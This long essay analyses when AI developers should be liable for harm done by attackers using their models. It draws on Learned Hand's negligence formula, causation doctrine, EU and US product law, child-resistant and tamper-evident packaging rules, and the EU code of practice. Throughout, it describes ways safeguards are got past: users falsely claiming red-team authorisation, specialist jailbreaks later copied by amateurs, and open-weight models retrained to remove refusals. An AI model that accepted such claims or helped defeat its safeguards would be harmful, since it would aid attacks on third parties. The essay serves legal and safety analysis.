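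Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended. He reviewed a century of similar cases and found no general rule. He explained that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Suppose a barge has a 1% chance of breaking loose and doing $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $10,000, so the owner should pay $4,000 for a watchman who would prevent it, but need not pay $40,000.

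Hand introduced the algebra tentatively ("Possibly it serves to bring this notion into relief") and put no numbers into it. He argued from the circumstances. A storm or a crowded harbour makes the danger greater, but the bargee must go ashore at times, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". In the rush of wartime traffic, the owner could expect that people moving other barges might be careless. Hand therefore held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, and whether the custom of the harbour should decide that.

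So the owner had to guard against other people's mistakes, but only when they were likely enough and the precaution was not too burdensome. Criminals are harder to plan for than hurried dock workers because they adapt to the precautions they meet, but the same comparison of likelihood and burden applies.

### Where skill enters the sum

For a safeguard on an AI model, P multiplied by L is too crude, because a safeguard rarely removes a danger completely and some attackers do not need the model. The expected loss that a safeguard averts is better written as:

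attempts × fall in success rate × share of harm due to the model × loss per success

As a group, skilled attackers usually make fewer attempts to misuse the model each year, because few people are experts. The share of harm due to the model is also usually smaller, because skilled attackers could do more of that harm anyway with other tools. A safeguard reduces how often attackers get the model's help, and skill can make this fall in success rate larger or smaller. Experts are better at getting past a safeguard, but they also succeed more often without one, so a good safeguard has more successes to prevent. The loss per success usually rises with skill, because an expert who succeeds can do far more damage than an amateur.

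The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer has a model that can help people break into computers and is considering three safeguards, each aimed at attackers of a different skill level.

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Fall in success rate | Share of harm due to the model | Loss per success | Expected loss averted | Cost of safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.9 | $50,000 | $8.1 million | $3 million |
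| Skilled criminals | 200 | 0.10 | 0.4 | $2 million | $16 million | $10 million |
| State teams | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | $500 million | $6.25 million | $60 million |

The safeguard against amateurs cuts their success rate by 1.8 percentage points, say from 2% to 0.2%, which means 180 fewer successes a year. About 18 of the amateurs it stops would break in another way, so the safeguard prevents 162 break-ins a year, at $50,000 each. Skilled criminals make far fewer attempts and depend less on the model, but each of their break-ins costs forty times as much. By Hand's test, a developer that omitted either safeguard would be careless.

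The safeguard against state teams, by contrast, prevents one successful attack every four years, and in nineteen cases out of twenty the state would have done the same harm without the model. The developer would be spending $60 million a year to avert $6.25 million of expected loss, and a court that followed Hand would not find it negligent for omitting the safeguard.

Yet the attack is entirely foreseeable, because the example assumes that states try it five times every year, and the developer could know that. An attack can be foreseeable and still not be worth guarding against. Whether it is worth guarding against therefore separates the amateur who typed "recon this" from the specialists who spend six months on a jailbreak, which foreseeability alone could not do.

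Now suppose that a successful state attack would cost $50 billion instead of $500 million, perhaps because it shuts down a country's electricity grid for weeks. The expected loss averted rises to $625 million, more than ten times the cost of the safeguard, so a developer that declined it would now be careless. The safeguard becomes worth its cost once the loss per successful attack reaches $4.8 billion, even though the attackers are no more skilled or numerous than before. A developer might therefore have to make the same model withstand state teams for one kind of misuse and only amateurs and ordinary criminals for another.

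The burden of a safeguard has to include what honest users lose, such as the debugging help that Fable 5's classifiers block, as well as the developer's own spending. Safeguards against skilled attackers are likely to block more honest use, because a skilled attacker's questions look much more like a security professional's than an amateur's do.

The rows are also not independent. Suppose the $10 million safeguard would stop every amateur that the $3 million one stops. A developer that installs only the $10 million safeguard prevents $24.1 million of expected loss, and adding the $3 million one would prevent no more. The developer should therefore compare the cost of each further safeguard with the further loss it prevents, given what is already in place. A victim's lawyer will make the same comparison to look for one affordable measure that the developer left out.

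Shared methods are a more serious problem for the table. A jailbreak that only an expert team could find may be used just a handful of times at first, but once it is published, 10,000 amateurs can copy it. Most of the expected loss from the experts' discovery then comes from people with no skill. The developer of a hosted model can often wait and fix the weakness after publication, which is much cheaper than finding every such weakness in advance, but the developer of an open-weight model has to account for these amateurs before release.

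### Would the attacker have done it anyway?

A careless developer owes a victim nothing unless its carelessness caused the harm. Under the basic test, called but-for causation, the victim must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Hand applied this test to the *Anna C*. He reasoned that the bargee's absence had not caused the barge to break adrift, because the men adjusting the mooring lines would have ignored any protest from the bargee. But a bargee on board would have found the leak and called for the pumps. The owner could therefore recover in full for the propeller damage but had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

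A victim who sues an AI developer has to show that better safeguards would have kept the attacker from using the model, and that the attacker would not have done the harm without the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues assumed both in an example of misuse, in which an attacker builds a computer worm that he could not have built without the model, or with a model that had reasonably effective safeguards.

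If the attacker is an expert, the developer can argue that the attacker could probably have found another jailbreak, and if not, could have written the worm himself or used a different model. Choi expects factual causation to become difficult in this situation, when a developer says that further safety measures could not have prevented the injury.

The victim has to show that the claim is more than 50% likely to be true. In the invented example, the safeguard against amateurs would have stopped nine out of ten who succeeded, and nine out of ten of those would have failed without the model. The chance that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm to a particular victim is therefore 81%, which meets that standard. For a victim of the skilled criminals, the chance is at most 40%, even if the safeguard would have stopped every one of them, and for a victim of the state teams it is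 at most 5%.

By Hand's test, the developer that skipped the $10 million safeguard was careless, but every victim of the skilled criminals who had only these averages as evidence would lose. With a loss of $50 billion, the safeguard against state teams would be the best value of the three, yet the people it protects would find it hardest to prove that its absence hurt them. Courts in some states compensate patients when a doctor's carelessness reduces their chance of recovery. That rule would suit these cases, but the courts have mostly limited it to medicine.

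Victims may have better evidence than averages, such as the OALABS logs, which show how little of the hacking the amateur did himself. But a specialist who uses a model for two steps of a long operation leaves much less of a record, and one who runs an open-weight model on his own computer may leave none. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone whose bank login is stolen may never discover that AI was involved.

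An attacker's skill does not always help the developer, however. The alleged leader of the Seoul ring already knew how to hack. Police accuse him of about 30 break-ins over nearly a year before he started using AI tools, and 60 in the 44 days afterward. At his earlier pace he would have committed about four in 44 days, so if the allegations are right and nothing else changed, more than nine in ten of the later break-ins would not have happened in that period without the tools. He may also have worked harder or had more help. Even so, the figures are a reason not to assume that a competent criminal would have done all the same harm by hand, because a model that teaches him nothing may still let him attack many more victims.

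Developers may also argue that the attacker would have switched to a competitor's model. If that were a complete defense, every developer of a similar model could use it and none would be liable. A federal judge rejected a related argument in *In re Equifax, Inc., Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (N.D. Ga. 2019). Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had lost the personal details of nearly 150 million Americans, argued that the plaintiffs could not rule out other breaches as the source of the fraud against them. The judge declined to create what earlier courts had called a "perverse incentive", under which no company is liable as long as enough others have lost data too.

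The comparison is imperfect because nobody in the Equifax case yet knew which breach the thieves' information had come from. When an attacker has used Claude, the source is known, and only the use of a competitor's model is hypothetical. One way to stop developers from using each other's models as an excuse is to ask what the attacker would have done if competitors had also taken reasonable care. This does not solve the problem of open-weight models already in circulation, which the attacker could have used.

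### Objections to the formula

The formula's obvious weakness is that its inputs are hard to estimate. Nobody knows how many skilled criminals will try to misuse a model next year. The developer of a hosted model can count only the attempts it detects, and an open-weight developer can hardly count any. Modest errors can also change the answer. The example puts the model's share of the harm at 0.4, but if the share is below 0.25, the safeguard against skilled criminals is no longer worth its cost, and a jury would struggle to choose between those figures. Justia's commentary on Hand's opinion calls the formula "somewhat misleading" because each variable can be evaluated in so many ways, but still finds it useful for understanding the purpose of negligence law.

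Judge Learned Hand applied his formula without figures, and juries often can too. Testing whether a model believes a user who claims to be on a red team takes a few minutes, so a jury can conclude that a developer should have run that test without knowing whether amateurs would otherwise do $5 million or $50 million of damage. The formula helps much less in close cases, which the two sides have the least reason to settle before trial.

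Some people object more strongly to putting a price on deaths. If a break-in closes a hospital and a patient dies, the loss in the formula must include a value for the patient's life, which the company then weighs against its own costs. The company keeps the money it saves by leaving out a safeguard, while the patient never agreed to the risk and gains nothing from it.

But a court probably could not avoid the trade-off altogether. A developer could prevent some deaths by making its model refuse every medical question, but other people might die because they did not get an answer. A court would then have to weigh lives against lives. Weighing a life against engineers' salaries is much less comfortable, and a jury might reasonably expect a company to spend well beyond the break-even point to protect strangers.

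Very large losses at tiny probabilities are the hardest to assess, and they are what many people worry about most with AI. In the $50 billion version of the example, the safeguard prevents one disaster every 80 years. If the true figure is one every 8,000 years, the expected loss averted falls back to $6.25 million a year and the safeguard is again a waste of money. But the disaster might cost $5 trillion, which would bring the figure back to $625 million a year. Because there is no record of such disasters to estimate from, anyone can get the answer they want by imagining a worse catastrophe or a smaller probability.

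Multiplying probability by loss also treats a one-in-eighty chance each year of losing $50 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $625 million a year. A country could absorb the smaller yearly loss quite easily, but a sudden loss of $50 billion might bankrupt insurers and hospitals and cause further damage that the calculation omits. This is a reason to spend more on preventing catastrophes than the formula implies.

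Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages may not make a developer spend even that much. A developer that could pay $3 billion before going bankrupt faces expected damages of at most $37.5 million a year from attacks by the state teams, and would save money by omitting the $60 million safeguard. Judges also sometimes find ways to limit liability that they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate". Van der Merwe and colleagues think safety requirements set in advance are the obvious supplement for harms on this scale.

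### "We were the victims of a sophisticated attack"

Courts have much more experience with companies that were hacked than with companies whose models hackers used. The cases differ somewhat because a hacked company holds the victims' data and is itself a target. But both require deciding how much protection against criminals was reasonable, and hacked companies have a strong incentive to emphasize how skilled their attackers were.

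In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times and took payment-card details from more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, sued Wyndham for unfair business practices. Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). The court described the test for unfairness as a cost-benefit analysis very like Hand's, although the FTC's case was not a negligence claim. The test weighs the probability and expected size of the harm at a given level of security against the cost of stronger security.

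Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it has been "victimized by criminals". The judges could think of no reason or authority for this principle, and they cited the Restatement rule that a foreseeable crime does not excuse someone whose job was to guard against it. Wyndham relied on the fact that a crime had occurred, not on the hackers' skill. It would have had difficulty arguing that they were skilled, because in the first attack they repeatedly guessed user names and passwords. The FTC alleged that at least one hotel's system used the word "micros" for both.

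The Third Circuit noted that the FTC accused Wyndham of having no firewall at all at critical points and of letting some users keep the factory-set password, rather than of having weak firewalls and weak passwords. A jury can recognise that such a safeguard is missing without knowing anything about the attackers. But if an AI developer has a classifier and the complaint is that it was too weak, the jury has to know which attackers the classifier should have stopped.

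Wyndham also complained that nobody had told it exactly what security the law required. The court replied that a business is not entitled to enough precision to "eliminate all close calls". It was enough that Wyndham could foresee that a court might find fault with its practices, certainly after the second attack. The court did not decide whether those practices failed the test. An AI developer that wants a court to specify, before it releases a model, how skilled an attacker it must foresee is likely to get a similar answer.

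The hackers in the Equifax case may have been working for a state. On March 6, 2017, researchers reported a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free program that Equifax used on its website. The program's makers issued a free patch the next day, and the Department of Homeland Security published a warning. According to the plaintiffs, Equifax circulated the warning internally but never installed the patch. The hackers got in through the flaw in May and went unnoticed for eleven weeks.

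Equifax argued that the criminals had caused the harm. In January 2019 the judge rejected this argument at the pleading stage, when a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The judge considered the crime foreseeable because Equifax had seen other large companies lose data, had suffered breaches of its own and had ignored experts who warned that its systems were dangerously deficient. A year later, a grand jury charged four members of China's army with the attack, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*. When ruling, the judge therefore did not have to consider whether a foreign army's involvement should make a difference.

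On Hand's reasoning, the attackers' military backing should make very little difference to whether Equifax was careless. The patch cost nothing to buy, and installing it would have kept out everyone who had read the public warning, including attackers without such backing. The value of a precaution depends on all the attackers it would stop, not just those who got in. The same reasoning applies to a developer whose model accepts a spy's claim to be red-teaming.

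A state team might have found another way into Equifax even if the company had installed the patch, but that is an argument about causation, and it depends on the company's other defences. The charges could also have helped Equifax dispute the plaintiffs' losses. It would be harder to blame this breach for later fraud, because an army that steals data for intelligence has less reason than a criminal gang to open credit cards in the victims' names.

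Companies do win some of these cases. On May 27, 2026, a federal court in Michigan dismissed a suit by former employees of A-Line Staffing Solutions, whose personal information had appeared on the dark web after a ransomware attack. Inside Class Actions' *Standing Found but Negligence Fails* (2026) presents the ruling as typical of suits in which the plaintiffs show enough injury to have standing but fail to state a claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *A-Line Staffing Defeats Workers' Lawsuit Over 2024 Data Breach* (2026), the employees had not connected any fraud closely enough to the breach, and the judge held that timing and correlation could not establish causation. A radiology company won in Arizona in August 2025 because the plaintiffs had not shown that it owed them a duty to prevent the harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *SimonMed Imaging Snags Win in Suit Over February Data Breach*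 (2025).

Neither ruling rested on the hackers' skill, but the Michigan ruling could still help an AI developer sued over an expert's attack. The expert's victim might have little evidence beyond a rise in break-ins after the model's release, which would show only timing and correlation.

Other negligence claims have survived the same early stage, including one against the owners of a Philadelphia casino (Mealey's, *Only Negligence Claim Survives Dismissal In Casino Ransomware Attack Case*, 2026). A suit over MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, is closer to the position of an AI developer because some of the claims are against the software's supplier, Progress Software. A federal judge in Massachusetts let negligence claims proceed against Progress and four groups of businesses that used the tool (Grande, *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame*, 2025). However, the hackers attacked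 Progress's product, whereas the amateur in the OALABS logs used Anthropic's own product, which gave Anthropic more control over him.

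## What does product-safety law mean by foreseeable misuse?

Product-safety rules require manufacturers to plan in advance for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, whereas in a negligence case a jury decides after the harm what a careful company would have guarded against. Examples of foreseeable misuse include people standing on chairs, children swallowing pills, and factory workers removing guards that slow them down. It is less clear whether the phrase covers misusing a product to commit a crime.

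A common starting point is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also called Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. The EU's AI Act has its own definition of foreseeable misuse, in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, also has its own definition. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), does not define misuse but describes it in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles.

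| Text | Unintended use that the maker must expect |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, Guide 51 | Use that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour" |
| European Commission, AI Act, Article 3(13) | Use that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems |
| European Union, Cyber Resilience Act, Article 3(25) | The same, without the mention of other AI systems |
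| European Union, Product Liability Directive, recital 31 | "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances" |

Under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a product's intended purpose is determined by the maker's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If a developer forbids hacking in those documents, every hacking request counts as misuse, but the developer must still plan for misuse it can reasonably foresee.

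None of the definitions mentions skill. "Readily predictable" comes closest, because anyone could have predicted that users would pretend to be authorised, while a jailbreak that takes specialists six months to find is foreseeable only in a general way. The AI Act's reference to other AI systems may also matter, since it seems to cover an attacker who uses one AI system to send another thousands of jailbreak attempts.

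The definitions also leave open whether the behaviour has to be lawful. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC addressed this in non-binding guidance, *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021). The guidance limits foreseeable misuse to "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour in good faith, which can include deliberate misuse. It calls use in bad faith, or use that the user knows is unlawful, "abuse", which manufacturers need not consider except in some areas such as security.

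According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, a standard for medical devices similarly treats sabotage as "abnormal use", separate from foreseeable misuse. The institute would also classify a hospital technician's switching off a respirator's alarms as abnormal use.

Under this approach, the amateur who breached 14 companies was an abuser, no matter how predictable his story was. But an AI developer that trains its model to refuse hacking requests is arguably working in security, where the exception applies.

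The Cyber Resilience Act is a security law written with attackers in mind. It defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that "an adversary" could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". The definition excludes attacks that work only in a laboratory but does not otherwise limit the adversary's skill. The Act mainly protects products and the networks they connect to from attackers, so it fits less naturally when someone uses a sound product to attack somebody else. It also largely leaves stand-alone cloud services to another EU law. It might cover a coding agent that people install on their computers, together with the developer's servers that the agent depends on.

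### What the new European directive changes

Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers software, even when it runs on the developer's servers, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, so Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, stays under the 1985 rules unless Anthropic substantially modifies it.

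If the hospital in the earlier example were in Europe, the dead patient's family could claim under the directive, but it would not cover most of the 14 companies' losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work. A leak of personal data is not enough by itself, though the victim may have a claim under data-protection law.

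A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer could reasonably expect people to use the product. The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, listed "use and misuse" among these circumstances. The final article refers only to "use". Misuse appears in a recital, with the examples of a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. Another recital limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and CEN and CENELEC chose the same words.

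These passages suggest that the legislators were thinking of careless people, but other parts of the directive clearly deal with criminals. A cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. Under Article 13, the manufacturer of a defective product must pay in full even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage, and the related recital gives the example of someone exploiting such a vulnerability. So Krook's defence for sophisticated jailbreaks would not work under the directive once the victim had proved a defect.

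But the victim must first prove the defect, and the attacker's skill may matter a great deal then. The public can reasonably expect an AI agent not to break into a hospital for a stranger who claims to have permission. It is much harder to argue that the public is entitled to a model that withstands six months of attacks by specialists.

A developer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Courts will judge this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, regardless of what the company knew. This is stricter than negligence law, which requires only the knowledge a prudent developer would have. For a hosted model, the relevant period lasts as long as the developer controls the model, so the argument fails soon after somebody publishes the jailbreak. The developer also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after release if the cause was a missing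 safety update it could have supplied.

The directive imposes less liability on open-weight developers. It excludes free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity. It also does not hold a manufacturer liable when a product's owner fails to install a safety update, and an attacker will never install an update that makes the model refuse his requests. But a company that builds a free model into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the model.

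Developers will probably also cite the recital under which information is not a product. This argument resembles OpenAI's defence in the Florida shooting cases, that ChatGPT only supplied facts. The argument may succeed for a chatbot that answers a question, but an agent that finds a weakness, writes the attack and runs it does more than supply information.

### American law on misuse and missing guards

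In the United States, the closest product-liability claim is for a design defect, assuming a court treats the model as a product. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Some states also allow a claim based on what ordinary consumers expect, which is closer to the European test.

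The victim therefore usually has to show what the developer should have built. In the amateur's case, that might be an agent that requires better proof of permission before it attacks a stranger's server. The developer would reply that honest security professionals would lose a useful tool, and the jury would weigh that loss against the added safety. A victim of the specialists would need to describe a model that could resist them for six months and remain useful, and quite possibly nobody knows how to build one.

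Comment m of the Restatement says that sellers need not guard against "every conceivable mode of use and abuse". Comment p adds that some misuse is "so unreasonable, unusual, and costly to avoid" that a seller has no duty to design against it. The amateur's behaviour was unreasonable but not unusual, and the developer could probably have made his story less effective at modest cost. The specialists' attack is unreasonable, unusual and costly to stop. Comment p separates the two cases better than the word "foreseeable" does, because it includes cost.

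American courts disagree about whether a manufacturer is liable when someone deliberately removes a safety device. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine because the gate got in the way of its work. A 17-year-old employee's hand went through the hole and was badly injured. The manufacturer had reason to know what its customer was doing, but New York's highest court held that it was not liable, "however foreseeable" the modification was. The court said a manufacturer need not design a product that is "impossible to abuse or one whose safety features may not be circumvented".

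The same court later limited this rule. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it let a claim continue against the maker of a forklift whose overhead guard was designed to be removable. New Jersey's supreme court was more generous to injured workers in *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984). It held that a manufacturer can be liable for an accident with an altered machine if the alteration was foreseeable and a safer original design would have prevented the injury.

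Retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals closely resembles cutting a hole in the gate. Under *Robinson*, the developer would have a strong defence even if it knew that people would do this within days. The victim could answer with *Lopez*, because the developer chose to publish the model in a form that anyone can alter. A jailbreak of a hosted model fits *Robinson* less well, because the user types into the box the developer provided and does not alter the product. The guard is still in place but has failed.

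### Do rules written for careless users reach criminals?

Developers can cite a case in which manufacturers were not held liable for criminals' misuse of their products. In 1993, terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with explosives made partly from fertiliser. The Port Authority, which owned the buildings, sued fertiliser manufacturers, arguing that they could have used additives to make their products harder to turn into bombs. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999). It held that the companies had no duty to foresee what the bombers would do to the fertiliser, and that the bombing was a superseding cause.

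This approach has practical reasons behind it. A manufacturer can study careless users' past accidents and design to prevent similar ones, but criminals adapt to new safeguards. Customers also have to pay for those safeguards, and most of them would never use the product to make a bomb. Guide 51's notes on predictable behaviour mention children, elderly people and people with disabilities, whom safer design is meant to protect from the product.

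Ramakrishnan lists product law's special focus on consumers' interests as one way it could distort liability for general-purpose models. The amateur was the consumer of Claude Code and got what he wanted from it, but the people who needed protection had no part in the sale.

But the AI Act's drafters did not limit their definition to lawful behaviour, and some criminal behaviour is easy to foresee. It would also be strange to read a law about AI systems in a way that excludes the misuse that many people worry about most. Guide 51 ranks safe design above guards, and guards above instructions, partly because experience shows that guards "can fail or be violated". A clause in the terms of service that forbids hacking is only an instruction, and criminals are unlikely to obey it.

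The best argument for treating criminal use as foreseeable misuse is based on the purpose of a safeguard. The Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so, and the recital's example is a smoke alarm. A classifier that blocks requests for help with hacking also exists only to prevent damage. If an obvious lie gets past it, the developer can hardly reply that it designed the classifier for honest people. This argument may persuade a court that the classifier was defective, but a developer that never installed a classifier could avoid the argument, and the court would then have to rely on the public's general expectations.

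Under the current AI Act, an amateur attacker probably counts as a foreseeable misuser. Under the current Product Liability Directive, his victims would do better to argue that the model had a security defect than that he was a foreseeable user. In the United States, they would have to persuade a court that an AI agent that does the hacking itself is different from fertiliser, which terrorists have to turn into a bomb.

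### A test panel of four-year-olds

Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and recommends that standards include ways to test whether a protective measure works. American rules on child-resistant packaging describe such tests in unusual detail.

Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970 to keep young children away from medicines and household poisons. The packaging has to be significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but not difficult for normal adults to use properly. The Act does not require "packaging which all such children cannot open".

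The test procedure is in section 1700.20 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Up to 200 children aged 42 to 51 months take part, and an adult tests them in pairs. Each pair has five minutes to try to open the packages. If they fail, the adult opens one in front of them, once and at normal speed, and they have another five minutes. The adult tells children who have not tried using their teeth that they may.

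At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, before an adult demonstrates how, and at least 80% must still have failed after the full ten minutes. With 200 children, the package passes even if 30 open it before the demonstration and another ten open it afterward. For pills in individual blisters, only the 80% standard applies, and a child counts as having opened the package after reaching more than eight pills, or fewer if that could cause serious harm.

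A second panel tests whether adults who need the medicine can open the packaging. It consists of 100 people aged 50 to 70, and 90% of them must open the package, and close it again if it is meant to be reclosed. They have five minutes the first time and one minute the second. Until the 1990s the adult panel was aged 18 to 45. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which runs the programme, raised the ages partly because older people who struggled with the caps were leaving them off, which put children at risk again. Patients can still ask a pharmacist for an ordinary cap.

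Gregory Rodgers (1996), in *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs*, estimated that the packaging prevented about 460 deaths of young children between 1974 and 1992. Such packaging is therefore well worth having even if one child in five can open it.

Parts of this test would suit an AI model well. The demonstration makes it possible to measure how well the package works once people have been shown how to open it. An equivalent test could give amateurs a fixed time to try to get dangerous help from a model, then give them a published jailbreak and let them continue. A second panel, corresponding to the older adults, could measure how often a safeguard obstructs legitimate users, such as the programmers whose routine debugging requests Fable 5's classifiers block.

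### Sealed bottles after the Tylenol murders

Unlike children who open medicine bottles, the person who prompted the rules on tamper-evident packaging intended harm. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had filled with cyanide. The police have never solved the case. Within weeks, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued packaging rules for most over-the-counter medicines.

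The rules, in section 211.132 of title 21, require a seal or other barrier that can reasonably be expected to give shoppers "visible evidence" of tampering. The label must describe the seal so that shoppers know what to look for. The seal must also have a distinctive design that nobody could copy with "commonly available materials" or "commonly available processes". This requirement comes close to specifying how capable an attacker manufacturers must plan for, because it covers a poisoner with supplies from an ordinary shop but does not necessarily cover one with specialised equipment. Manufacturers must also seal two-piece gelatin capsules, the kind the Chicago poisoner used.

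The rules do not require a package that nobody can open. They offer little protection if a factory worker poisons the medicine before sealing it or a customer never looks at the seal. In 1998, the FDA changed its term for the packaging from "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident", which more accurately describes what a seal can do.

Diane Elsroth, a young woman in New York State, died in 1986 after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule from a bottle with the new tamper-resistant packaging. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made Tylenol, then stopped selling it over the counter in capsules. Her family sued, and a federal judge ruled for the companies without a trial in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988). By the time of her death, everyone in the industry could foresee another poisoning, but the package had three tamper-resistant features, more than the FDA required, and the judge held that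 it was not defective.

An AI developer would like to be in the same position, with a published requirement to meet and a good defence if an unusually capable criminal still gets through. Regulators made this possible for medicines by deciding in advance whom the package had to withstand and how much failure to accept. They set the testers' ages, the time allowed and the pass rate for resistance to children, but for poisoners they specified only the materials and processes that the seal had to resist, presumably because they couldn't recruit a representative group of poisoners to test it.

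The 80% pass rate would be a poor standard for AI. A child who opens a bottle mainly endangers himself, and the four in five who can't open it are still safe. If one amateur in five gets past a model's safeguards, each of them can attack many strangers and tell the other four how to do it. The children in the test also get only ten minutes, while an attacker can keep trying for a month.

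## What do AI laws and proposed duties of care say about attackers?

Legislators can decide in advance how capable an attacker AI developers must plan for, much as the FDA did when it required seals that nobody could copy with common materials. They have rarely done so for misuse. A European code describes a team of attackers by its size, budget and working time, but only for attempts to steal a model. California, New York and Illinois define the harm they want to prevent in some detail but don't describe who might cause it.

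### The European code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. It requires their developers to carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity, but it does not describe the adversary.

Much of the detail comes from a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, and others must show this another way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The experts who led work on that chapter assumed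 it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of whole populations or important decision-makers. For weapons and cyberattacks, the risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the damage they can do. Signatories therefore have to consider both unskilled and skilled attackers, because lower barriers matter most for amateurs and greater damage matters most for people who could already attack without help.

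The developer then writes scenarios in which the harm could happen and tests the model against them. The tests must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant scenario. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, for example by giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training. Testers who only type simple questions might conclude that a model cannot help design a pathogen, when somebody with better tools could get it to.

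This is the closest the code comes to a rule about the skill of people who misuse a model, but the skill level required depends on the scenario the developer writes. If the scenario involves one biology student who uses a chatbot for a month, the testers need to be only as good as that student at drawing out the model's abilities, although the code separately requires them to use state-of-the-art methods. If the scenario involves a team that retrains the model to remove its refusals, the testers have to retrain it too.

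A developer has some freedom to choose its scenarios, but they must be appropriate, and the chapter lists the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among possible sources of risk. The developer of an open-weight model would have trouble defending a scenario in which nobody retrains the model, because anyone who downloads it can do so.

Signatories must make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking and retraining given as examples, and must take into account how they release the model. "Sufficiently" means enough to keep the risk acceptable, so one signatory can prepare for amateurs and another for expert teams while both follow the rule.

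The chapter describes testers more precisely than attackers. A tester might qualify with a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field, and the chapter treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. The hypothetical specialists with six months to find a jailbreak would have much longer. But testers get better access than any outsider, including a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, a view of its internal workings, so they may find in a month what would take outsiders much longer.

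### What makes a risk acceptable

A signatory may release a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, using criteria that it sets itself and must justify. For the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also needs a safety margin for errors in its tests and the possibility that attackers get around its safeguards.

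The rule on acceptable risk does not mention cost, unlike Judge Learned Hand's formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the danger. A signatory that left out a safeguard because it was expensive would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable, though by criteria it had written itself.

Before release, the developer must send the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification and describe the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The publication of a jailbreak that anyone can copy would be one such condition. If the justification relies on the months of specialist work needed to break the model, the developer should therefore explain what happens once somebody posts the jailbreak online.

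The code does not forbid a developer from accepting the risk from state teams, but the developer would have to defend that decision to the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from August 2, 2026 by demanding information, obtaining access to models or recalling them. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

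### A more exact rule for thieves

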